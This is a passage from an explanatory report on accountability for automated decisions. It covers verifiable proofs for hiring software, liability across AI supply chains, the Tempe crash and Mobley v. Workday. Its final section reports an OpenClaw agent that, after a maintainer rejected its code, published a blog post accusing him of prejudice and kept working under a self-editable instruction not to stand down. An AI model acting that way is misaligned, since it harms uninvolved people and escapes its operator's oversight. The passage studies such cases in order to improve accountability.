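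The design also does not prevent the Department from adding invented applications and, if one of them won, giving the place to anyone it liked. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and point to research on electronic voting, which has developed ways to show that nobody has added extra votes.

### How a proof can keep its contents secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the vendor says its software adds an applicant's points for tests to her points for experience and deducts nothing for a career break. The vendor wants to prove this without revealing any of the points.

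To commit to a number m, the vendor chooses a secret random number r, calculates 2ᵐ × 3ʳ, divides it by 23 and publishes the remainder. The applicant has 3 points for tests and 4 for experience, for a total of 7.

| Secret number | m | r | 2ᵐ × 3ʳ | Published remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test points | 3 | 5 | 8 × 243 = 1,944 | 12 |
| Experience points | 4 | 2 | 16 × 9 = 144 | 6 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 128 × 2,187 = 279,936 | 3 |

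The vendor uses the sum of the two earlier random numbers, 5 + 2 = 7, for the total. The investigator sees only the last column. She multiplies 12 by 6 to get 72, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 3, which matches the commitment to the total. The check works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so 2³ × 2⁴ is 2⁷ and 3⁵ × 3² is 3⁷. If the software had deducted a point, the vendor would have committed to a total of 6. With the same random number, the published remainder would be 13, and the check would fail.

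The investigator learns nothing about the individual points, because any number of test points can leave a remainder of 12 with a suitable r. In this small example, the vendor could cheat in a similar way, because a total of 6 with r = 3 also leaves a remainder of 3. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute.

To prove the result of a whole program, engineers translate the program into a long series of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, and prove that the committed values are consistent at each step. Multiplication needs a more elaborate proof than the addition above. In the hiring case, the vendor would publish one commitment to its software. For each applicant, it would add separate commitments to her application and her score, and a proof that the software produces that score from that application. Since every proof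 would refer to the same software commitment, applicants could see that the vendor had used the same software for all of them. If an applicant sued, a court could order the vendor to open the commitments.

### How large a neural network can these proofs cover?

A neural network performs mostly additions and multiplications, but a language model needs billions of them to process even a short text. Proving that they were done correctly takes far longer than doing them.

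Published proving times vary widely. *DiFR* (2025) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) give figures for earlier proof systems. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proving time on ordinary processors for GPT-2, a 2019 language model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the fastest recent times. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, and a pass is one run of the text through the model.

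| Model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Proving time | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Small models | 1.1–1.5 billion | Main operations, 512 tokens | 41–59 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | One generated token | 2,646 seconds | *DiFR* |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | One complete run | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI* |
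| Llama 2 | 13 billion | One pass | 803 seconds | *DiFR* |
| Larger model | 13 billion | Main operations, 512 tokens | 131 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different hardware and texts of different lengths. The times in *zkLLMPoT* also cover only the benchmarked operations, so a complete proof might take longer. Checking a proof is much quicker, taking less than half a second in *zkLLMPoT* and 2.36 seconds for the complete run of the 7-billion-parameter model.

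*DiFR* says these proofs require too much computation to be practical for language models. It cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter model, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments. The estimate for the commitments is probably too high, because an operator can commit to a model's parameters once and reuse the commitment, as Liang, Guo and colleagues do. Hiring software may also need much less proving than a chatbot. If it reads an application and gives a single score, the vendor has to prove only one pass per applicant. At 803 seconds each, 400 applications would take nearly four days, and at 131 seconds they would take about fifteen hours. An employer could wait that long, although somebody would have to pay for the computing.

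Researchers are trying to reduce the time further. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a network separately, so that many machines can share the work. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) divides the largest calculations into smaller ones and merges the partial proofs into one. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes milliseconds, but its proofs are about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for the slower system. They also include some of the model's parameters, which reduces the secrecy that makes zero-knowledge proofs attractive to a vendor.

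Model size remains an obstacle. BigScience's BLOOM has more than thirteen times as many parameters as the largest model in the table. A vendor wanting to prove its scores could choose a smaller model, or a simple points formula that would take little computation to prove.

Proofs can also support tests of a model before anyone uses it. *zkLLMPoT* describes a test in which the developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how the model performs on them. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. The test can compare the model's errors on two sets of texts, so a regulator could use it to compare job applications with and without career breaks. Although the paper's title refers to a "proof of training", the method does not prove how the developer trained the model. Proving that would take far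 longer. An earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

The regulator would still have to confirm that the vendor used the tested model on real applicants. Kroll and colleagues report that officials in many American jurisdictions have used updated voting software instead of the certified version. The tested model may also differ from the one in use because of rounding. Liang, Guo and colleagues use a copy of the model with its parameters rounded to whole numbers on a fixed scale, which makes the calculations easier to prove. If the vendor used the original model for hiring, an applicant close to the cut-off might pass with one version and fail with the other.

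### A proved rule can still be the wrong rule

The visa program of 2011 was faulty, but it ran exactly as coded. If the State Department had committed to that code in advance, it could still have given every entrant a valid proof that the results followed from the committed program. Kroll and colleagues therefore want an oversight body to check that the program implements the law. In their design, an inspector could run the program with two different seeds, and would have noticed the visa program's fault when both runs selected the same winners.

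A programmer can go further and prove mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Aircraft manufacturers already use this method, known as software verification, for some critical systems. But the specification itself may be wrong. In a later chapter, Kroll separates whether a system follows its rules from whether those rules are the right ones. For example, the vendor's proof shows that the software took no points off the applicant's total, but the software might have given her only 4 points for experience because of the career break.

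Some fairness rules are precise enough for a vendor to prove that it followed them. The vendor could have its software score each application twice, with the applicant's gender reversed the second time, and prove that the two scores were equal. But Kroll warns that changing someone's gender while leaving everything else the same rarely produces a meaningful comparison. The applicant's file would still contain the two years at home, and software that penalised time at home could pass the test while putting mothers at a disadvantage.

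Lawyers and engineers also have to turn legal duties into specifications. This is easy for the four-fifths rule, which is already a calculation, but much harder for a general ban on discrimination. Kroll and colleagues explain that legislators often leave laws vague on purpose. They may agree only on general wording, they cannot foresee every case, and they may want courts or agencies to work out the best solution over time. A program needs exact instructions, so if nobody else supplies them, a programmer decides what the law means for everyone the software is used to assess. Voters cannot remove that programmer, who may know little about the policy. Participants in the workshop described by Albiston and colleagues remarked that there is no "code court" to decide whether a program implements a law correctly, so courts offer limited help.

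Kroll and colleagues recommend that agencies work with developers to define properties that software must have and that can be proven. They do not expect this to remove all ambiguity, and they want courts to keep the power to review decisions afterwards. Programmers should therefore design systems that a court can examine, rather than wait for a perfect specification.

In the United States, an employer may find it difficult to correct a bad rule after applying it. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion test for firefighters because minority candidates had passed at about half the rate of white candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for discrimination before it discards results for this reason. The Court did not object to employers considering fairness when they design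 a test. Kroll and colleagues conclude that operators should look for discriminatory effects while designing the system. A public commitment makes this more important, because it fixes the rule before the operator sees the results.

### Would it be better to publish the code or an explanation?

A proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify. People who can read the code, or a full explanation of a decision, may find faults that nobody expected. Complaints about the winners' application dates alerted the State Department to its faulty draw. A proof also gives a rejected applicant little basis for challenging the decision. She learns that the vendor followed its rule but not what the rule was, even if the law gives her a right to an explanation.

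Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. They think an operator can prove important facts about software it keeps secret, and they point out that courts already work with incomplete information, such as when they seal juvenile records or restrict access to classified documents. Disclosure is not enough, in their view, because most people cannot read code and even experts miss serious errors in it. With machine learning, the code may show only how the system learns, not the rule it learned from the data. Published code also cannot show an applicant that the operator used it in her case.

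The French housing benefits system offers some support for this reply. *Accountable Software Systems*, by Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the computer scientist Denis Merigoux explained that French law requires the benefits agency to publish its source code. The code dates from 1995 and is written in COBOL, an old programming language, and Merigoux called it unreadable. The agency also had to publish a summary, which reduced about 300 pages to two and left out the special cases. Together, those cases covered every claimant.

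Merigoux proposed linking each legal provision to the code that applies it and to the calculation in each person's case. Claimants could then challenge errors more precisely, and the agency could correct them. A zero-knowledge proof does not provide this kind of explanation. Merigoux did not conclude that the agency should keep its code secret.

The case for secrecy also depends on the decision. If a tax authority published its method for choosing whom to audit, evaders could avoid the signs it looks for. A hiring vendor mainly wants to protect its business, which is a weaker reason to leave a rejected applicant without an explanation. Kroll and colleagues say that their methods can work alongside disclosure where appropriate. For example, the vendor could show its scoring rule to the regulator in confidence, explain the main reasons for a low score to the applicant, and prove to both that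 it had applied the same rule to everyone.

A court would also have to accept the proof as evidence. Few judges could check the cryptography themselves, so they would depend on expert witnesses. American courts took years in the 1980s and 1990s to accept DNA evidence and the methods used to test it.

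## Who answers when many people and companies built the system?

By this stage the investigator may know exactly what happened. The ranking software gave the applicant 41 points, would have given her 66 without the career break, and rejected her because the cut-off was 60. The investigator still has to work out who should answer for it, and the parties may each have a truthful reply. The company that trained the underlying model may have warned against using it to score people. The vendor can say that the employer chose the cut-off and let the software send rejections. The employer can say that it bought a product the vendor had tested, and its recruiters can say that they never saw the application.

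### Four barriers to accountability

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this problem in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. She identified four barriers to accountability for such harm: many hands, "bugs", blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper et al., 2022), which she co-wrote, reconsiders these barriers for machine learning.

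The barrier of many hands arises because no one person makes all the decisions. Managers divide them, separate groups of engineers write separate modules, programs rely on other programs, and a hardware fault can look like a fault in the code. In machine learning, some people also define the problem, others collect the data, and others train many versions of a model and pick the best by a measure they have chosen. A penalty for career breaks could come from old hiring decisions in the vendor's data, from a choice to predict length of service, or from a preference for the version with the best average accuracy. The vendor also relies on a general-purpose model that many people built. Even so, Cooper and colleagues think engineers can trace such harms, and they regard the difficulty as technical.

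Programmers often treat bugs as a natural hazard of large programs, which makes it hard to blame anyone for them. As tools improve, an error that was once unavoidable can come to count as careless. But machine learning makes the excuse more plausible, because a statistical model always gets some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If doctors used it on 10,000 people, about 600 would get a wrong result, and the developers could say they had expected this. But somebody decided 94% was good enough, and that person can still explain the decision.

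People also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Developers of machine learning have scapegoats that sound more scientific. Changing the order of the training examples can alter how well a tumour detector performs, so a developer might attribute a missed tumour to chance. Critics said Northpointe's model for predicting reoffending was racially biased. The company blamed the conflict between definitions of fairness, although it had chosen which definition to satisfy. Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it suggests that the algorithm itself is accountable. This is a fair criticism of the title of Kroll and colleagues' paper, but less so of its contents, since their redesigned visa lottery would require the State Department to prove what it had done.

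The last barrier is ownership without liability. The software industry claims strong property rights in its products while using licence terms to deny liability for harm. Cooper and colleagues add that vendors now cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. Manufacturers also blame users for misusing products that have confusing instructions or controls, and the researchers give Tesla's response to accidents involving Autopilot as an example.

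People created these barriers and can lower them. Cooper and colleagues' main evidence for this is research on fairness. Many computer scientists traced discrimination to skewed training data and developed methods to correct for it, when they could have dismissed it as an unavoidable error. This suggests a profession can stop accepting an excuse, but it does not show that any company answered to the people its model had harmed.

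The researchers also recommend strict liability, under which whoever is best placed to prevent a harm pays for it, even if no one proves they were at fault. The applicant would then not need to find out whose mistake lost her the interview, but she might never get an explanation of it.

### Who took the blame for the Tempe crash?

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applied the term to people who are blamed when an automated system they barely controlled fails. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation. Her examples included the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over when the autopilot disconnected.

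On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as safety operator, ready to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and some months earlier it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

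The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's inadequate oversight of testing. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on terms it did not disclose.

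Vasquez fits Elish's description only partly. Watching the road was her job, and she could have braked. But people find it very hard to stay alert while supervising a machine that seldom requires intervention, and Uber had designed the job that way. The NTSB criticized several parties, but only Vasquez was criminally punished. Prosecutors can far more easily show that a driver looked at a phone than find one criminal decision among the hundreds that shaped the software.

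An employer could put a recruiter in a similar position by naming her as the person who oversees the ranking software. If she has twenty seconds for each application and sees only a score, she can do little to correct a mistake, but the log will show her name beside every rejection. To make her oversight real, the employer would have to give her more time, a reason for each score and permission to overrule it.

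### Who does what inside the firm?

Many firms assign work in advance with a responsibility matrix. The common RACI version marks who does each task (R, for "responsible"), who must answer for it (A, for "accountable"), whom they consult beforehand (C) and whom they inform (I). Each task should have exactly one A, so that two managers cannot each assume that the other is in charge. The employer in the hiring case might complete the matrix like this:

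| Task | Head of recruitment | Recruiters | IT manager | Legal officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the software and check the vendor's test results | A | C | R | C |
| Set the cut-off score | A, R | C | I | C |
| Read each application before a rejection | A | R | – | I |
| Compare scores of applicants with and without career breaks | C | – | R | A |
| Keep the logs | I | I | A, R | C |
| Answer an applicant's complaint | A | C | C | R |

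The investigator can compare this matrix with the log. According to the matrix, the head of recruitment is accountable for ensuring that recruiters read every application, but the log shows that the same manager authorised automatic rejections. The investigator can then ask the manager whether they changed the procedure and forgot to update the matrix, or whether the recruiters never followed the procedure.

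A matrix can also create a moral crumple zone. The legal officer must answer for the comparison of scores but can't make it if the vendor holds the scores and refuses to share them. Before managers put an A in someone's column, they should check that the person has the information and authority to do the job. Managers also can't use an internal document to assign work to the vendor, so they need another way to divide duties between companies.

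### When does a deployer become a provider?

The EU's AI Act makes that division by law, although its high-risk duties will not apply to hiring until December 2027. As the provider, the vendor must manage risks, test the software, write the technical file and design the product so that people can oversee it. As the deployer, the employer must follow the instructions, give competent people the authority to oversee the software, monitor it in use, and ensure that any data the employer controls are relevant to the task. These duties broadly match what each company controls, since the vendor can change the model but only the employer can change what its recruiters do.

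A company can move from one role to the other. Article 25 lists three changes that turn a deployer, or anyone else, into the provider of a high-risk system:

| Change | Example in hiring |
|---|---|
| It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market | The employer rebrands the vendor's software and offers it to its subsidiaries |
| It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | The employer retrains the software on records of its own staff |
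| It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk | The employer sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants |

If one company rebrands another's system, the two may agree by contract to divide the duties differently. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system and it affects compliance with the Act or changes the intended purpose. Raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 would probably not be substantial if the vendor had built the setting for customers to adjust. The chatbot example is harder to judge if a single manager pastes in a few applications without telling anyone, and the employer might not know that it had taken on a provider's duties.

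After such a change, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that particular system. It must still give the new provider information, technical access and other help, unless it had clearly stated that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot developer can therefore avoid this duty by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. The employer would then have a provider's duties but much less help in meeting them.

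### What can companies settle by contract?

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The company that trained the vendor's open-weight model might therefore need an agreement with the vendor, even if it has never heard of the vendor.

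A careful employer would ask for more in its own contract. It could require the vendor to disclose its test results, give notice before changing the model and allow inspections. It could also ask for an indemnity, the vendor's promise to cover the cost if the software discriminates, but this would not free the employer from its duties to applicants. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes an attorney who says the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, has made clear that employers are liable for the mistakes of outside vendors.

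Contracts work best between parties that know what they are buying and can bargain over it. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue that companies in AI supply chains often lack both this knowledge and the power to bargain. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit beyond which a company cannot see who else is involved or what they are doing. The employer knows its vendor but perhaps not the firm whose servers run the model, and that firm may not know that anybody uses the model for hiring. The University of Cambridge's *How can we make AI supply chains more accountable?* (2023), an interview with Cobbe and Singh, adds that the companies in a chain and their activities can change quickly.

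They also found that control is concentrated. Cobbe says in the interview that advanced AI needs so much data and computing power that only Amazon, Microsoft, Google and a handful of others can develop it or run it as a service. A small vendor usually has to accept such a company's standard terms, which may exclude most liability, so the most powerful company in the chain can leave its customers with most of the legal risk. Cobbe and her co-authors' analysis of how the industry is organised explains why contracts may fail, but they did not count how often this happens. Contracts cannot help when nobody can identify the operator, as can happen with AI agents.

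### How can an investigator measure each party's contribution?

Lawyers often test for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened but for a particular fault. The test breaks down when two faults would each have been enough, because removing either one leaves the harm in place and so neither appears to be a cause. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that can handle such cases in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They call it the degree of responsibility, meaning how much a factor contributed to something that has already happened:

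degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the factor decisive. A factor is decisive if changing it alone would change the outcome. If no set of changes could make it decisive, its degree is zero.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five of the others had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–5, and any remaining supporter could have reversed it. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the winner gets only six votes, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and their degree is 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

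In the hiring case, assume that a recruiter who read the application would have invited the applicant to an interview. The applicant missed out because the software penalised her career break and because nobody read her application. Correcting either fault would have got her the interview, so each has a degree of 1. Now suppose the employer had also set a filter that rejected anyone with a gap of more than a year. The penalty and the filter would each have been enough to exclude her. The penalty becomes decisive only if someone first removes the filter, so k is 1 and the penalty's degree is 1/2. The filter's degree is also 1/2, for the same reason.

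| Case | k for each cause | Degree of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Vote of 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Two faults, both necessary | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Two faults, each sufficient | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The totals vary because each degree measures how close one factor came to deciding the outcome by itself. Six voters can each cast a decisive vote, and one voter's importance does not reduce another's. A court dividing compensation, however, has a fixed sum to share out, so the shares must add up to 100%. If the applicant lost €20,000 and the court treated two degrees of 1 as shares, it would award her €40,000.

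The court could convert the degrees to shares by dividing each by the total, but this would lose information. Two faults would get 50% each whether both were necessary or each was sufficient, although repairing one would have helped the applicant only in the first case. A jury setting shares of fault may also consider how badly each party behaved, which Chockler and Halpern's formula leaves out. In the Tempe crash, if either an attentive operator or working emergency brakes would have saved Herzberg, Vasquez's inattention and Uber's decision to disable the brakes both have a degree of 1, but a jury could still think one much worse than the other.

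If the employer added a third filter that would have rejected the applicant by itself, the formula would lower each filter's degree of responsibility to 1/3. Yet nobody would think the extra filter made the employer's conduct more acceptable.

Chockler and Halpern therefore calculate blame separately, by averaging the possible degrees of responsibility, weighted by how likely the actor beforehand thought each one was. If the vendor had thought there was a 10% chance that its software would decisively penalise a career break, and a 90% chance that it would have no effect, its degree of blame would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0, or 0.1. A vendor could lower this number by never testing its product, so an investigator would do better to use the beliefs a careful vendor would have had.

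### Can a rejected applicant sue the vendor?

An American court has been considering this question since February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers that used its software. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs at those companies. He says that all of them rejected him, one of them less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

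The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace (2024), a legal blog, it found that he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an "employment agency" under discrimination law. Mobley then added the argument that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. The EEOC submitted a brief arguing that Workday could be liable, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

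Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent argument in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* on 12 July 2024. The main federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. Appeals courts in other parts of the country had held that an outside company can be liable as an agent if an employer delegates one of its traditional functions to it. Rejecting applicants is such a function, and Lin found nothing in the laws to suggest that it matters whether a person or a program does it. She contrasted Workday with a spreadsheet company, which plays no part in the hiring decision when an employer uses its software to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty.

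Workday relied on an earlier appeal decision that individual supervisors are not liable as agents. Lin replied that Workday was not an employee with limited resources, and that its customers did not appear to control it tightly. She also asked Workday's lawyer about a case where a vendor knows that its tool screens out graduates of historically black colleges, but the employers using it do not know. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that, without liability for agents, nobody would answer for intentional discrimination in that situation. This is an example of the problem of many hands, and her reading of "agent" offers a way to avoid it.

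Lin decided only that Workday could be liable if Mobley's description was accurate, because a judge at that stage has to accept the facts in the complaint as true. She rejected the employment agency argument because Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those of disparate impact, which concern neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. On her reasoning, the vendor in the hiring case could well be an agent, because the employer let the vendor's software reject people. The company that trained the underlying model is closer to the spreadsheet maker, since the employer delegated nothing to it.

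In January 2026, a group of other applicants instead used a law on credit reports to sue Eightfold AI, another hiring platform, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*. They say the company compiled reports on them and used these to rank them, so their case does not depend on whether Eightfold was an employer's agent.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join Mobley's age claim as a group. DWT (2025) reports that Workday had argued its system could not reject anyone without the employer's participation, but for this purpose the court found it enough that Workday had allegedly participated in a discriminatory practice. In a ruling even closer to the hiring example, on 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs,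 such as gaps in their employment history (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday denies the allegations and says its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. Its website, as Lin quoted it in 2024, advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of much larger classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer decides whether and how to use them, and that the court can therefore judge agency only job by job.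 Workday is in effect using the number of companies involved as a reason applicants should not sue together.

Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, it weakens the claim that the software caused the rejections. But most applications are rejected anyway. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites figures of more than 356 million applications and 27 million offers through Workday's recruiting system in 2024, about thirteen applications per offer. A moderate bias could easily go unnoticed among so many rejections. To find it, someone would have to compare rejection rates by age, and Workday says the data it gave the plaintiffs do not contain ages.

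To remain in the age group, applicants must have had their applications scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI features. Workday says there is no evidence that this happened to the overwhelming majority of them. Applicants can hardly provide that evidence themselves, because Workday and its customers hold any logs of what the software did. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, its members could still sue individually, but each would first have to find out whether the software had scored them.

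## Who answers when an AI agent acts without step-by-step instructions?

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model work for days through accounts given to it by its operator (whoever sets the agent running). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, rejected the change. The project requires a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution, as he explains in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

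In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh explains that he had set the task aside for beginners. He spent longer describing the improvement than it would have taken him to make it, because a newcomer could learn from doing the work. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to the agent's post instead of his.

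At first nobody claimed the agent. Activity data on The Shamblog show that it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. The operator came forward anonymously after six days. In a statement reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Most of the operator's messages were a few words long, and when the agent reported a comment, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

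The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down. OpenClaw lets agents edit this file, and the operator did not know when that instruction had appeared. Shambaugh could not verify the operator's story. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had written it while posing as an AI.

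The news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that an AI system had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised publicly. Readers knew whom to blame and said so in more than 1,300 comments. The agent's operator eventually gave an explanation too, but stayed anonymous and so faced almost no consequences.

### Can an arrangement leave nobody able to answer?

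Most research treats failures of accountability as obstacles, such as Nissenbaum's four barriers, that better standards or audits could remove. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some failures cannot be fixed this way. They compare being an accountable actor, in Bovens's sense, to being a company director. An institution has to give someone either role, and it chooses people it expects to be able to perform it. Knowing the business is not enough to make someone a director. If an arrangement of people, software and institutions contains nobody able to perform the role of accountable actor, they argue, no effort within that arrangement can produce accountability.

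The researchers investigated when this happens by analysing 15 papers, chosen after a database search that returned 472 results, and 27 interviews they had already conducted for a broader project. Thirteen of the interviewees had technical jobs, seven were legal specialists and seven studied or managed the social side of AI. The researchers drew 20 conditions in nine categories from this material and wrote a diagnostic question for each, such as whether human oversight can keep up with the system's speed. They then answered the questions for OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and a security analysis, and detected 17 of the 20 conditions.

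| Category, in plain words | Conditions detected | Example from OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Too many actors | 4 of 4 | Hundreds of contributors and no designated owner |
| An actor that cannot be punished | 3 of 3 | The agent is software and has no legal personality |
| Unclear or ignored rules | 2 of 2 | It is disputed whether the EU AI Act covers open-source autonomous agents |
| Opaque systems | 2 of 2 | Outsiders could not reconstruct why the agent wrote the attack |
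| No moral capacity | 1 of 1 | The agent apologised, then went on submitting code elsewhere |
| Speed and change over time | 2 of 2 | The agent published before anyone could have intervened |
| Displaced blame | 3 of 4 | The agent's accounts looked like a person's |
| Claims that AI is beyond control | 0 of 1 | None found |
| Pressure for profit | 0 of 1 | None found |

The score of 17 is less striking than it looks. Some of the questions would get the same answer for any AI system. The ranking software in the hiring case, for example, is not a legal person and cannot learn from punishment either. The researchers also tested only one system, which they describe as the most autonomous agent on public record, and they acknowledge that this choice may have raised the score. Without results for a medical device or a credit-scoring system, it is hard to say what a normal score would be.

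The argument is also narrower than the phrase "regardless of effort" suggests, because it holds only while the current arrangement stays in place. Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions on a continuum. Firms can deal with some of them now, for example by naming a person who must answer for a system. New rules or a new system of liability would resolve most of the others, though the people who benefit from the current arrangement may resist. Only at the far end is accountability impossible in principle, because software cannot experience punishment or remorse, and even there a legislature can make a human answer instead.

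OpenClaw is an awkward example of impossible accountability, because there was always someone who could answer for the agent. The operator could read the agent's reports, correct it and switch it off, but Shambaugh had no way to find that person. The researchers also count the software's licence, which disclaims all liability, as a sign that accountability has failed. But a licence is an agreement between developers and users, and Shambaugh was neither. The case does show how easily the link between a harmful act and the person behind it can be broken. The researchers say the agent's human-looking identity came from OpenClaw's default settings, not from a deliberate disguise.

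### How could a victim trace an agent to its operator?

Shambaugh calls for rules that would make AI agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold operators liable and require platforms to enforce these requirements. An agent identifier would work much like a car's number plate. A registry would check the operator's identity and issue a number for the agent, which the agent would have to show whenever it posts, sends a message or submits code. The public would see only the number, but a court could ask the registry for the operator's name. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. With a registry, he could have made a complaint without starting one.

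An identifier shows whose agent it is, but not what the operator allowed it to do. For that, the operator can issue a signed delegation record. The operator holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Software uses the secret key to calculate a signature from the text of the record, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, and changing a word of the record makes the signature fail. An invented record for an agent like MJ Rathbun might read as follows:

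| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | No. 5521, running on OpenClaw |
| Operator | No. 8804, identity checked by the registry |
| Allowed | Read public code, propose changes, reply to comments on them |
| Allowed with approval | Publish anything about a named person |
| Other agents | May start them, with the same powers or fewer |
| Valid until | 28 February 2026 |
| Signature | Made with the operator's secret key |

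A code-sharing site would check the signature, the date and the list of powers before accepting anything from the agent. If the agent started a second agent, it would sign a second record that referred to the first. An investigator could then follow the records back through any number of agents to a human. Platforms are well placed to make these checks. According to The Shamblog, MJ Rathbun's code, comments and blog posts all went through GitHub, so one company could have asked for the record at each step.

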